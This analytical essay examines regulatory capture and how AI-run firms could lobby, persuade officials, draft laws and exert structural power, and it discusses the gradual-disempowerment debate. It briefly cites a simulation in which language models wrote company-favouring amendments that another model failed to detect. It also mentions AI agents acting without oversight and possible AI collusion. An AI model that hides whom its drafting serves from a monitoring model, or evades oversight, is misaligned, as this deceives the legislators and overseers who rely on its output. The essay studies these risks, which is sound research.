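Disasters can be evidence of capture, but even a clear regulatory failure doesn't show whether the industry's influence worked through outlook, jobs or information. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, treats the 2010 BP oil spill as a seemingly clear case of capture, because regulators failed abjectly and the industry had considerable influence over them. He finds capture harder to diagnose when an agency merely adopts policies that companies favour. Cultural capture also fits poorly with Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the industry act to get what it wants, since a shared education isn't the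 industry's doing.

### Counting channels in the AI industry

Wei and colleagues asked their experts which channels AI companies were using in early 2024. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels and asked which mattered most for AI policy. The table gives the number of interviews, out of 17, in which experts picked each channel.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
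| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, panels and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers and give them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold awkward facts and publicise flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence the press, which then influences officials | 7 |
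| Donations and gifts | Give money, or flattering invitations to speak | 4 |
| Information overload | Send more than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |

The flood of paper Wagner describes came up only once, when an expert mentioned the many industry comments on a set of federal AI guidelines. The experts worried far more about what companies withheld, such as the contents of their training data. Laffont and Tirole's model, in which information is worth most to a company when it stays hidden, fits this worry better than Wagner's theory.

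The experts disagreed about the revolving door. Two of them mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a clause in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted it. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Others did not think the problem was serious yet, and some expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret. On cultural capture, one expert described politicians who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", but nobody suggested that regulators identified with AI companies as Kwak thought they had with banks.

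The counts record what informed people had noticed, and some channels are much easier to notice than others. A lobbyist's visit to a congressional office is easier to see than a change in a regulator's outlook over ten years. Two of the interviews were with current or former congressional staff, and none was with anyone the researchers describe as working at a regulatory agency. The researchers also chose not to contact people then working for companies that develop general-purpose AI. No American rules on such systems were yet in force, so the experts had no enforcement to observe. We therefore can't conclude from fifteen mentions of agenda-setting and one of information overload that agenda-setting is fifteen times as common, or that it works better.

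In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles using their own list of 27 patterns, ranging from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim". Two researchers read each article and marked the patterns they saw, and the team identified 249 cases. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

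Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 shared articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent. The researchers had drawn the shared articles from a collection about regulation and capture, so the gap is to be expected and doesn't measure how much AI companies lobbied.

The 249 cases also depend heavily on judgement. On first reading, the two researchers marked exactly the same patterns in only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common in 35. They settled the differences by discussion. Many of the patterns aren't ways of influencing a regulator. For example, a company that breaks copyright law counts as a case even if it has influenced nobody in government.

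Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how far capture extends or whether these patterns affect regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture by AI companies as an emergency. They may be right, but patterns found in news stories are not enough to establish that.

Even if everyone agreed on the labels, news coverage would be a biased sample of an agency's decisions. Suppose an agency makes 200 decisions and industry pressure distorts ten of them. Reporters cover eight of those ten, because they make good stories, and two of the other 190. Anyone who relied on the coverage would conclude that industry had distorted 80 percent of the agency's decisions, when the true figure is 5 percent. Coverage can also understate industry's influence. Wilson expected industry to do best on dull, technical matters, and reporters are most likely to miss those concessions.

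To find out how well a channel works, researchers have to compare decisions in which companies used it with similar decisions in which they didn't. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues could do this because senators left office at different times. Neither of the AI studies includes such a comparison, and the researchers had very little to compare because so few binding rules on AI were in force at the time.

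## Which forms of influence AI-run firms would strengthen

Lobbyists spend much of their day reading and writing, which AI systems do quickly and cheaply. Nobody has documented an AI-run firm lobbying a government, so we have to judge what such a firm could do from the tools that companies, campaigners and officials were using by 2026.

In the best-known argument, published on Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier expect AI to be especially good at microlegislation. An automated lobbyist would write many small changes to a bill and predict whether a human reader would notice that they matter. It would estimate what each change is worth to the client, then work out which legislators and allies to approach. Sanders and Schneier thought existing tools could already do some of this work, but called the full-scale use of AI to plan lobbying "theoretical, but plausible". People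 would still have to supply the access and the money.

Sanders and Schneier describe a 2013 Massachusetts bill that limited the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy campaigners liked it, but Sanders and Schneier say Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. People found that opportunity themselves, but an AI system could look for similar ones in every bill in every state.

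### When an attempt pays

A firm gains from trying to change a law when

Δp × V > C.

Here Δp is how much the attempt adds to the chance of success, V is the change's value to the firm, and C is the cost of the attempt. If an attempt adds one percentage point and costs $200,000, it is profitable only if the change is worth more than $20 million. If the attempt costs $2,000, the threshold falls to $200,000, and far more clauses are worth that much.

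The hundredfold cut is an assumption, since nobody has measured how much AI lowers the cost of a lobbying campaign. The effect also depends on which costs fall. Suppose $150,000 of the original $200,000 pays for research and drafting, and the other $50,000 pays for people who can get a meeting.

| Attempt, adding 1 percentage point to the chance of success | Expected cost | Smallest prize worth pursuing |
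|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | $200,000 | $20 million |
| AI cuts every cost a hundredfold | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| AI cuts only research and drafting a hundredfold | $51,500 | $5.15 million |
| AI cuts every cost a hundredfold, but each attempt has a 1 percent risk of a scandal that costs $300,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |

If access still costs $50,000, the firm will ignore any prize below $5 million even when research and drafting are free.

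An ordinary company can buy the same tools as an AI-run firm, but somebody there has to approve each attempt to influence a law. If approval takes $3,000 of managers' and lawyers' time, a $2,000 attempt costs $5,000 in total. Managers may not want to consider a clause worth $200,000 at all. An AI system that already ran a firm's strategy could approve attempts itself, so an AI-run firm would probably pursue many small gains that other companies pass up.

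Cheaper campaigns would also weaken Olson's obstacle to collective action, at least for businesses. If a campaign that was sure to succeed cost $10,000 instead of $5 million, a small firm with $20,000 at stake would pay for it alone, though a consumer with $2 at stake still wouldn't.

### Watching bills and pricing clauses

AI is probably further along at monitoring bills than at any of the other tasks. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, used an OpenAI model to judge whether particular bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. Most were not, so always answering "irrelevant" would usually have been right, but the model was more accurate than that. It also drafted letters asking the sponsors of relevant bills to change them.

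*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, includes the same task. The prompt gives the model a bill's title and summary and the company's description of itself from its annual report. The researchers expected higher accuracy if the model had more information, especially about the company. An AI-run firm could supply that information, because the system that read the bills could also read the firm's contracts and accounts.

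McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that lobbyists and state legislators now use AI to transcribe hearings posted on YouTube, which lets them follow hundreds of bills across committees and states. The company FiscalNote markets a bill tracker to government bodies. The tracker sends alerts about new bills, helps with drafting and forecasts which bills will pass.

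Finding a profitable clause is harder than noticing a relevant bill. To find Alder's twelve words in the delivery-tax example, a system would have to connect a legal definition to a figure in the company's accounts. The essay on Schneier on Security calls this the real challenge, because an economic model cannot use the text of an amendment until something turns it into numbers. *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which language models sometimes wrote amendments that favoured a company without another model identifying the company.

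No legislature is yet known to have enacted a profitable clause that an AI system found. If a case appears, it may well be in tax law, because a firm can recalculate its tax bill under each version of a definition, while the financial effect of a safety standard is much harder to estimate.

### Fifty versions of one bill

Today's language models can easily draft legislation, but little is known about how lobbyists use them to do so. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, told McQue that policy staff worry about lobbyists bringing AI-written amendments to a committee, which might then adopt the text without a legislative lawyer reading it. She didn't know of any examples, but this is only weak evidence that it isn't happening, since lobbyists have no reason to mention that AI wrote an amendment.

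ALEC circulates one text for each model bill, and legislators sometimes copy its mistakes. An AI system could write a separate version for each state, using that state's definitions and naming its agencies. These versions would contain fewer mistakes and share much less wording. A search for matching text, like the one in 2019, might find fewer copies even if industry were writing more of the bills.

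The Schneier on Security essay predicts that AI will make the most difference in state and local government, because most lobbyists work in only one state or in Washington. If a firm spent $2,000 in each of 50 states, $100,000 in total, and had an independent 1 percent chance of getting a clause passed in each, it would have a 39 percent chance of succeeding in at least one. The chances wouldn't be independent, however. Virginia's privacy law became a template for other states, so the first success may be worth much more than the clause itself.

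### Persuading legislators and voters

A firm that can draft fifty bills can also write a different letter to every legislator. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would take such letters seriously, using GPT-3, which is now long out of date. Students wrote letters from left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them to produce more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

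Legislators replied to the AI's letters only about two percentage points less often than to human-written ones. The gap was virtually zero on gun control and health, and about four points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some letters contained signs that an AI had written them, such as one from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father. A reply suggests that the office took the writer for a real constituent, but it doesn't show that the letter affected a vote.

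Newer models can also change people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to persuade online survey participants on ten British policy questions, in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the questions and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

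The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

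In a separate experiment, AI and professional canvassers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, they found that the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect its effect on donations.

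These results suggest that an AI-run firm could persuade voters to support its position and then encourage them to write to their representatives. They are much weaker evidence that it could persuade the representatives. The participants had agreed to chat with a stranger and had no staff to check what they were told, and the AI's advantage was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. If lobbying mainly subsidizes allies, as Hall and Deardorff argue, an AI system's ability to produce 37 claims in one conversation may be useful mostly for giving an ally an answer to every objection, provided somebody checks the answers.

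### Comments and allies

The most prominent "AI" campaign against a regulator may have involved very little AI. Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7 to 5 in June 2025 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency usually receives only a handful of comments on a proposal, but it had received more than 20,000 opposing this one through CiviClick, a platform that advertises an AI message generator with randomised wording.

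The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) used public records to uncover the campaign. After publication, CiviClick's chief executive told the newspaper that AI had not written these letters. He had said earlier that the campaign approached more than half a million people, so about one in 25 would have had to respond, which is possible without AI.

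When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed writers, five answered, and three said they knew nothing about the comments. Five answers are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false. People inside the agency thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the vote. But one member who voted against the fees objected to their cost to households, and the consultant behind the campaign said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the fees. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes similar disputes in the Bay Area and North Carolina, where people also denied sending messages in their names.

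There is better evidence that AI wrote the letters in a campaign from August 2026. A group called Neighbors for Strong Communities wanted California's attorney general to stop opposing Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. In The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, a film researcher who opposed the merger says she typed a message thanking the attorney general for trying to block it. The group's software returned a letter in her name that urged him to drop his opposition and included a memory of hardship she had never described. The vendor's founder, a registered lobbyist, says the software helps people tell their real stories, and users can review a letter before sending it. This is one opponent's account, and it doesn't show how many people sent letters they disagreed with.

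To recruit real allies rather than just produce letters, an AI system could search lobbying reports and old comments for companies that would gain from the same clause, then draft a position that suits all of them. Sanders and Schneier imagine software that maps legislators and interest groups as a network and predicts how a contribution or an ally's endorsement would affect a vote. Nobody has shown that this works in a real campaign.

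### When both sides have the tools

The threshold calculation treats the firm as if nobody were trying to stop it. A contest model named after Gordon Tullock adds an opponent. Let x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> be the effort of each side, c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> the cost of a unit of effort, and V the prize, which for now is worth the same to both. Side 1 wins with probability x<sub>1</sub>/(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>). Each side adds effort until another unit costs as much as it is expected to bring in, which gives

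V · x<sub>2</sub>/(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)² = c<sub>1</sub> and V · x<sub>1</sub>/(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)² = c<sub>2</sub>.

Dividing one equation by the other gives x<sub>1</sub>/x<sub>2</sub> = c<sub>2</sub>/c<sub>1</sub>, so side 1 wins with probability

c<sub>2</sub>/(c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>).

The table applies this to a firm and its opponents fighting over a clause worth $1 million, with effort measured in pages of argument.

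| Cost per page | Firm's pages | Opponents' pages | Spending by each side | Firm's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for both | 2,500 | 2,500 | $250,000 | 50% |
| $10 for both | 25,000 | 25,000 | $250,000 | 50% |
| $10 for the firm, $100 for its opponents | 8,264 | 826 | $82,645 | 91% |

If both sides' costs fall equally, neither gains an advantage or saves any money, and the official has to read ten times as many pages. If only the firm's costs fall, it wins 91 percent of the time while spending a third as much as before. Its opponents spend less because they can see they will probably lose.

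Even when both sides have the same tools, the side that can raise less money remains at a disadvantage. If the clause is worth V<sub>1</sub> to the firm and V<sub>2</sub> to its opponents, and their costs are c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>, the firm's chance of winning becomes V<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>/(V<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub> + V<sub>2</sub>c<sub>1</sub>). Suppose the firm has $1 million at stake, and a citizens' group can raise only as much as if it had $50,000 at stake. With equal costs, the firm wins 95 percent of the time, however cheap the tools become. If the group's costs were a tenth of the firm's, the firm would still win two times out of three.

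Citizens' groups can use many of the same tools. ModernAction, for example, drafts people's letters to Congress and asks them for a personal detail, such as a child's school closing because of wildfire smoke. Cheap tools may help most where a group would otherwise give up. If AI cut the cost of reading to a tenth, the health charity in the food-packaging example could have all 9,000 of the manufacturers' pages checked for $9,000 and spend the other $31,000 on a reply. But the manufacturers could respond by filing 90,000 pages, which would cost the charity $90,000 to check.

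Hackenburg and colleagues also think cheap persuasion could help small charities against richer rivals. But they warn that large organisations may make better use of the most capable systems, and that AI developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A developer that kept its best model for its own lobbying would come closest to the one-sided case in the table.

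Legislators and their staff can read only so much, but the contest model also assumes that every page counts. Suppose an office can read 200 letters a week and 150 constituents write, so the staff read every letter. If a campaign adds 1,350 letters, the staff can read only 200 of the 1,500, and on average only 20 of those will be from the original 150 people. The campaign crowds out most of the original letters even if nobody in the office believes what it says.

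Something like this may already be happening in Britain. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026) relays a Guardian report that about half the emails to one Labour MP's office now involve AI in some way. Some of those emails probably come from constituents with real problems who wanted help with their writing, so the figure doesn't measure manipulation.

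Officials once gave weight to letters partly because writing them took effort. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* includes letters to elected officials and comments on regulations among 50 examples of tasks that AI makes easier. If officials respond by ignoring written comments, as the law professor Ryan Calo fears in McQue's article, AI-run firms would lose the channel where they had the greatest advantage. Ordinary citizens would lose it too, and most have no other way to reach an official.

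### AI tools inside government

AI companies may also influence the law without lobbying, because officials now use their products to write it. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) reports that a Brazilian municipality passed the first known AI-written law in 2023, and that its legislators didn't know ChatGPT had drafted it. In July 2025, Virginia's governor ordered every state agency to use software from the start-up Vulcan Technologies to help cut regulation by a third. McQue also lists the US Department of Education and a South Carolina campaign group as users or possible users of the software, but Vulcan's chief executive denies working with either.

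The US Department of Transportation plans to go further. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department wanted to draft rules with Google's Gemini and have them ready for White House review within 30 days. Salon's version of the story, *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), quotes the department's general counsel telling colleagues, "We want good enough." One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. According to Ascher (2026), officials seemed to think that AI could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing a regulation.

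Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, used ChatGPT to write laws and policies for about 20,000 people. When he heard that a data centre might come to the city, he wanted an ordinance on its energy and water use, and found rules that another Georgia county had proposed. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, depends on data centres.

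AI tools could make officials less dependent on industry. Sanders and Schneier suggest that one tool might help a legislator's office as much as several extra staff, at far lower cost. Priestley, a legislator with no office or paid staff, used AI to research how other states protect the personal data they hold. That led her to consult the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and to introduce a bill based on California's law. Without AI, a lobbyist might have been the only person offering to do the research.

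But the supplier of the tool may have its own interests. Google's parent company also owns Waymo, whose driverless cars the Department of Transportation regulates. If Gemini tended to suggest rules that suited Waymo, staff with 20 minutes for a draft might not notice. No published evidence shows that Gemini does this, or that any AI developer has tilted a model's legal drafting in its own favour. When Priestley asked a model about the dangers of AI, she half expected it to play them down, and was surprised when it gave her evidence of them.

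The choice of model affects the text it drafts. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had six families of models draft constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. Over 40 sessions, the drafts shared a common core of rights, but their other emphases differed consistently between families. One family devoted half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while another devoted 12 percent. The exercise didn't test whether any clause would benefit the company that made the model, so it doesn't show a bias towards vendors. Researchers could test for that bias by asking several companies' models to draft the same rules on AI liability, for example, and checking whether each model's draft favours its own maker.

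Models could also spread industry's wording even if they aren't biased towards their makers. Calo points out that models learn from existing laws and may therefore repeat what legislatures have already done. Because so many states followed Virginia, a legislator who asks a chatbot for a typical state privacy bill may well get something close to Amazon's draft, without Amazon or the chatbot's maker arranging it.

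## Which forms of influence still need people

Amazon's privacy bill reached the Virginia senate through two human intermediaries, the lobbyist Meade Spotts and Senator Dave Marsden. An AI system could now draft such a bill for almost nothing, but it could not introduce one, and Marsden might well have ignored an email from software he had never heard of.

### What a person adds

Only a legislator can introduce a bill or vote on it, and a company cannot hire someone else to do so. This limits AI-run firms no more than other firms. An AI-run firm would look for legislators who already agreed with it and offer them the free research and drafting that Hall and Deardorff describe.

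Lobbyists are harder to do without. A legislator with ten minutes to decide whether a safety rule would close a factory can't check the claim, so she relies on somebody who would suffer for misleading her. If a lobbyist earns $300,000 a year because legislators believe her, and expects to work for another ten years, one exposed lie could cost her $3 million. She therefore has good reason not to lie for a $50,000 fee. An AI-run firm that supplied accurate figures for years might earn similar trust. But if its owners could close it and reopen it under another name within days, it would have little to lose, and a sensible legislator would discount whatever it sent.

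An AI-run firm that lacks a reputation could hire lobbyists who have one. AI agents have no legal personhood (Kolt 2026, *Superintelligence and Law*), but a company does, so it can sign a contract with a lobbying firm even if software chose the lobbyists and wrote their instructions. It would also be buying the lobbyists' contacts, which clients already pay for. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost about a quarter of their revenue when that senator left office. The firm could also join a trade association, which speaks for a whole industry and need not say which member asked for a clause.

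Job offers are a weaker means of influence for a company with hardly any jobs. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an official keeps quiet in return for the prospect of later work. An AI-run firm could instead offer her a consulting contract or send its legal work to the law firm she joins. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a human being, so even a company run entirely by software has at least one board seat to offer. An official who wants colleagues and promotion would probably still prefer to work somewhere else.

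It is less clear whether influence through friendship still needs people. A bank supervisor can't befriend a firm's analysts at her daughter's football practice if the firm has no human analysts. However, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that a growing number of people describe AI models as close friends. An official who talks to an assistant all day might in time pick up its outlook. The company that trained the assistant would have more chance to shape that outlook than an AI-run firm that used the same model, but nobody has measured how much either could influence officials this way.

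Companies with many workers can ask them to call their representatives. An AI-run firm would have to ask its customers instead, which can work. In 2015 Uber gave New Yorkers a version of its app, named after Mayor Bill de Blasio, that showed long waits and invited them to email him to oppose a planned cap on the company's growth. The city dropped the plan within days, though it imposed a cap three years later. Forging letters costs less than mobilizing real customers, but the letters become a liability once an official contacts the supposed writers.

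Companies also need people to give money to federal candidates. Federal law bars companies from giving candidates their own funds, so a company's political action committee (PAC) has to raise money from individuals, mainly the company's managers, shareholders and their families. Each may give the PAC at most $5,000 a year. If 2,000 managers give $500 each, the PAC raises $1 million. An AI-run firm with two managers and ten shareholders could raise at most $60,000 a year, not counting their families, and a PAC with so few contributors has a lower limit on what it can give each candidate.

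The firm could still spend unlimited amounts of its own money on independent election advertising, or give directly to candidates in states that allow it, such as Virginia. It could not host a fundraiser, but its hired lobbyist could. In McKay's study, hosting a fundraiser was associated with much better odds of getting an amendment.

### Refusals and leaks

Each of these people can refuse, talk to a reporter or testify under oath. Kulveit and colleagues see the same protection inside government, where officials apply the law with some discretion and members of the security forces can refuse orders. If software ran a company, its outside lobbyists might be the only people left who could object.

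Past capture relied on willing people, as did much of the influence that fell short of capture. These people included the sponsors of the asbestos bills and the PwC staff who used the Treasury's confidential plans. Most lobbying is legal and respectable, so a lobbyist often has no obvious reason to turn the work down.

A firm can get around refusals by asking more lobbyists. If nine in ten would reject it as a client, a firm that asked twenty would still have an 88 percent chance of finding one who accepted. Involving more people raises the risk of a leak, however, because one person is enough to expose a campaign. If each person who knows about it has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that somebody does is 64 percent when fifty people know and 10 percent when five do. Both calculations assume that people choose independently, which colleagues rarely do. The main advantage of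 an AI-run firm would therefore be that fewer people need to know the plan.

A lobbyist was the source of one of the largest leaks about corporate influence. Mark MacGann, who led Uber's lobbying in Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 2014 to 2016, gave the Guardian more than 124,000 internal files in 2022. The files, dating from 2013 to 2017, recorded undisclosed contacts between Uber and Emmanuel Macron, then France's economy minister, whom the company treated as an ally. Macron's office said his post naturally involved meeting companies. Uber blamed its former leaders and said it would make no excuses for conduct that did not fit its present values. MacGann, who had earlier disputed his pay with Uber, said he was partly responsible for what the company had done and repeated his account to a committee of the European Parliament.

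MacGann did the lobbying himself and exposed it about six years after leaving, so he did not restrain the campaign while it lasted. But without him the public might never have learned how it worked. He could reveal so much because he had seen the strategy and had the files. An AI-run firm could give each hired lobbyist one clause and a short list of legislators, and nobody outside the firm could then describe the rest of the campaign.

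The law can also punish people in ways that would have no effect on software, such as barring them from their profession, as happened to PwC's Peter Collins. It is less clear who would answer for an AI system's decisions. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that corporate law lets firms use AI on a large scale without settling who is responsible when the AI in effect makes the decisions. Kolt describes a similar problem, in which a start-up founder's AI agents work without oversight and may break the law while gathering data or pitching to investors. A lobbyist for an AI-run firm might then be the easiest person for a prosecutor to reach, which gives her a reason to ask what she is delivering on the firm's behalf, or to charge more for delivering it.

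AI systems might refuse some requests themselves. Kolt discusses "legal alignment", which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules and respect legal values. A system built to obey the law should decline to forge a constituent's letter, but it would have little reason to decline most of the work in these cases, since drafting a bill for a friendly senator is legal.

### Influence that needs no messenger

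In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business holds a "privileged position" because governments depend on companies for investment and jobs but cannot order companies to provide them. Political scientists call this kind of influence structural power, and it can work without any lobbyist.

Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, explains Lindblom's later essay on the subject with the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. The idea might appeal to many voters. But if companies responded by cutting jobs or moving abroad, voters would suffer and might blame the government, so no party proposes it. No company has to threaten anything, because politicians can foresee the result. To get investment, a government has to offer inducements. A 1978 review in The New York Review of Books lists subsidies, tariffs, tax rebates and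 publicly funded research among them. (The same review reports that Mobil Oil paid for a newspaper advertisement attacking Lindblom's arguments.)

Influence of this kind fits Carpenter and Moss's test poorly. If a government drops a rule because it fears a slump, the claim of capture fails at the third step, because this can happen without any company intending or doing anything. An open warning comes closer to meeting the test. Good Authority, a political science website, quotes the Swedish industrialist Jacob Wallenberg, who spoke before an election of a risk of "entrepreneurs leaving the country or electing to do other things".

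Lindblom's account can easily overstate the power of business. If every government depends on business, business should nearly always win. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, writes that earlier scholars struggled to reconcile this supposed dependence with how often business loses political fights. He expects researchers to focus more on particular states and large firms, and less on a structure that helps all companies alike.

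His own work with Raphael Reinke, which Good Authority describes, does this for the bank rescues of 2008. Hank Paulson, the American Treasury secretary, made all the major banks, including healthy ones, take public capital. When the head of Wells Fargo complained, Paulson warned him that the bank's regulator would declare it short of capital. The healthy banks' participation subsidised the weak ones and got taxpayers a better deal. British officials wanted HSBC in their plan too, but HSBC refused and threatened to go to court. It had large deposits in other countries and could risk annoying its home regulator, whereas the American banks depended on the American market. So a company's structural power depends partly on how easily it can leave.

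A firm's influence also depends on what the government would lose. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* uses Tesla's factory in the German state of Brandenburg to illustrate what Lindblom called the privileged position of business. The factory employs thousands of people. An AI-run firm with a few dozen workers would have to point to the tax revenue it generates instead. The table compares two imaginary firms in a state that taxes wages at 5 percent and profits at 6 percent. The AI-run firm saves $396 million in wages, spends $146 million of that on computing, and keeps the rest as profit.

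| Firm | Workers | Wages | Profit taxed in the state | State tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | 5,000 | $400m | $100m | $26.0m |
| AI-run firm, all profit taxed in the state | 50 | $4m | $350m | $21.2m |
| AI-run firm, 80 percent of profit booked elsewhere | 50 | $4m | $70m | $4.4m |

If the AI-run firm pays tax where it operates, losing it would cost the state almost as much revenue as losing the ordinary firm, but voters would mind much less. A governor who loses the ordinary firm has to answer to 5,000 people without work and to the owners of the shops where they spent their wages. By contrast, a $21 million budget gap gives few people a personal reason to blame the governor.

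The last row may be the most realistic. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that multinational AI companies can avoid tax by moving ownership of their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. This makes it easy for a firm to leave, but it also leaves the state with little to lose when the firm goes. Partly for this reason, Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI use at the point of sale. An AI-run firm would probably have the most bargaining power where it paid a lot of tax and had not yet chosen a site, because a data centre is hard to move once it is built.

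A government may also come to depend on what the firm supplies. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, restraining its development will have more obvious immediate downsides. A city that ran its benefits office on one company's system would hesitate to shut that company down, even if it employed few people. The paper adds that job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI. An AI-run firm with few workers may therefore lose the argument that it provides jobs and also face opposition from the people it replaced, who can vote.

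### If states needed their citizens less

Lindblom asked what governments owe to companies because they depend on them, and Kulveit and colleagues ask the same question about citizens. They argue that states serve their people partly because people vote, and partly because the state can't function without their taxes, their labour, and soldiers and police who are willing to obey. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, they suggest that this dependence helped push rulers to build schools and extend political rights.

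AI could gradually weaken that dependence. Companies replace workers because the software is cheaper, so the state gets less of its revenue from wages and more from AI profits. The state automates its own offices and parts of its security forces, so it needs less cooperation from the public. The companies use their growing wealth to lobby for rules that speed up the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this can happen without any AI system seeking power, since each company and agency only does what its competitors are doing.

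Irwin and colleagues give a formula, from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, for the most that a state can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax on it rises. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American income at about 60 percent. With α at 0.4 and ε at 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of national income. If labour's share fell to 10 percent, the limit would be less than 10 percent, and a government that wanted to maintain its spending would have to raise most of its revenue from capital or consumption.

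Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, as a precedent. These governments tax their citizens little and can use the money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. Irwin and colleagues go further, saying that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in how they are ruled. Norway is harder for the theory to explain, because it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. Its democracy was already well established when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth, though one country is weak evidence.

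Pensioners are another difficulty for this argument. They do little paid work and few could serve in an army, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners benefit from institutions that states built when they needed most of their people, and nobody has yet observed a democracy that needed hardly any of its people.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) calls Kulveit and colleagues' argument one of the smarter ones on the subject but far from convincing. It asks when humans were ever in control, and why ownership of AI would not stay spread among many people, given how cheaply others can copy a good model. It also objects that individuals have always been powerless against a united society, yet societies rarely unite against one person, and that Kulveit and colleagues make no real case that AI systems would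 collude against people. The ownership objection is much stronger than the collusion objection, which mostly doesn't apply because their argument needs only competition.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own the capital, so the income from AI will go to them by default. If AI systems somehow earned income of their own, governments could tax it at more than half and give the money to people. The essay acknowledges that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose labour they no longer needed. But it predicts that power will end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials, and argues that there is no good reason why they should lose it too, unless the AI systems they rely on are working against them. It also argues that a gradual change leaves time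 to respond.

The tax remedy depends on a government that still wants to share the money, and the essay has already acknowledged that governments would have less reason to. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this problem, warning that the state gains leverage over people who live on its payments. Having time to respond may not help much either if the beneficiaries are writing the rules by then.

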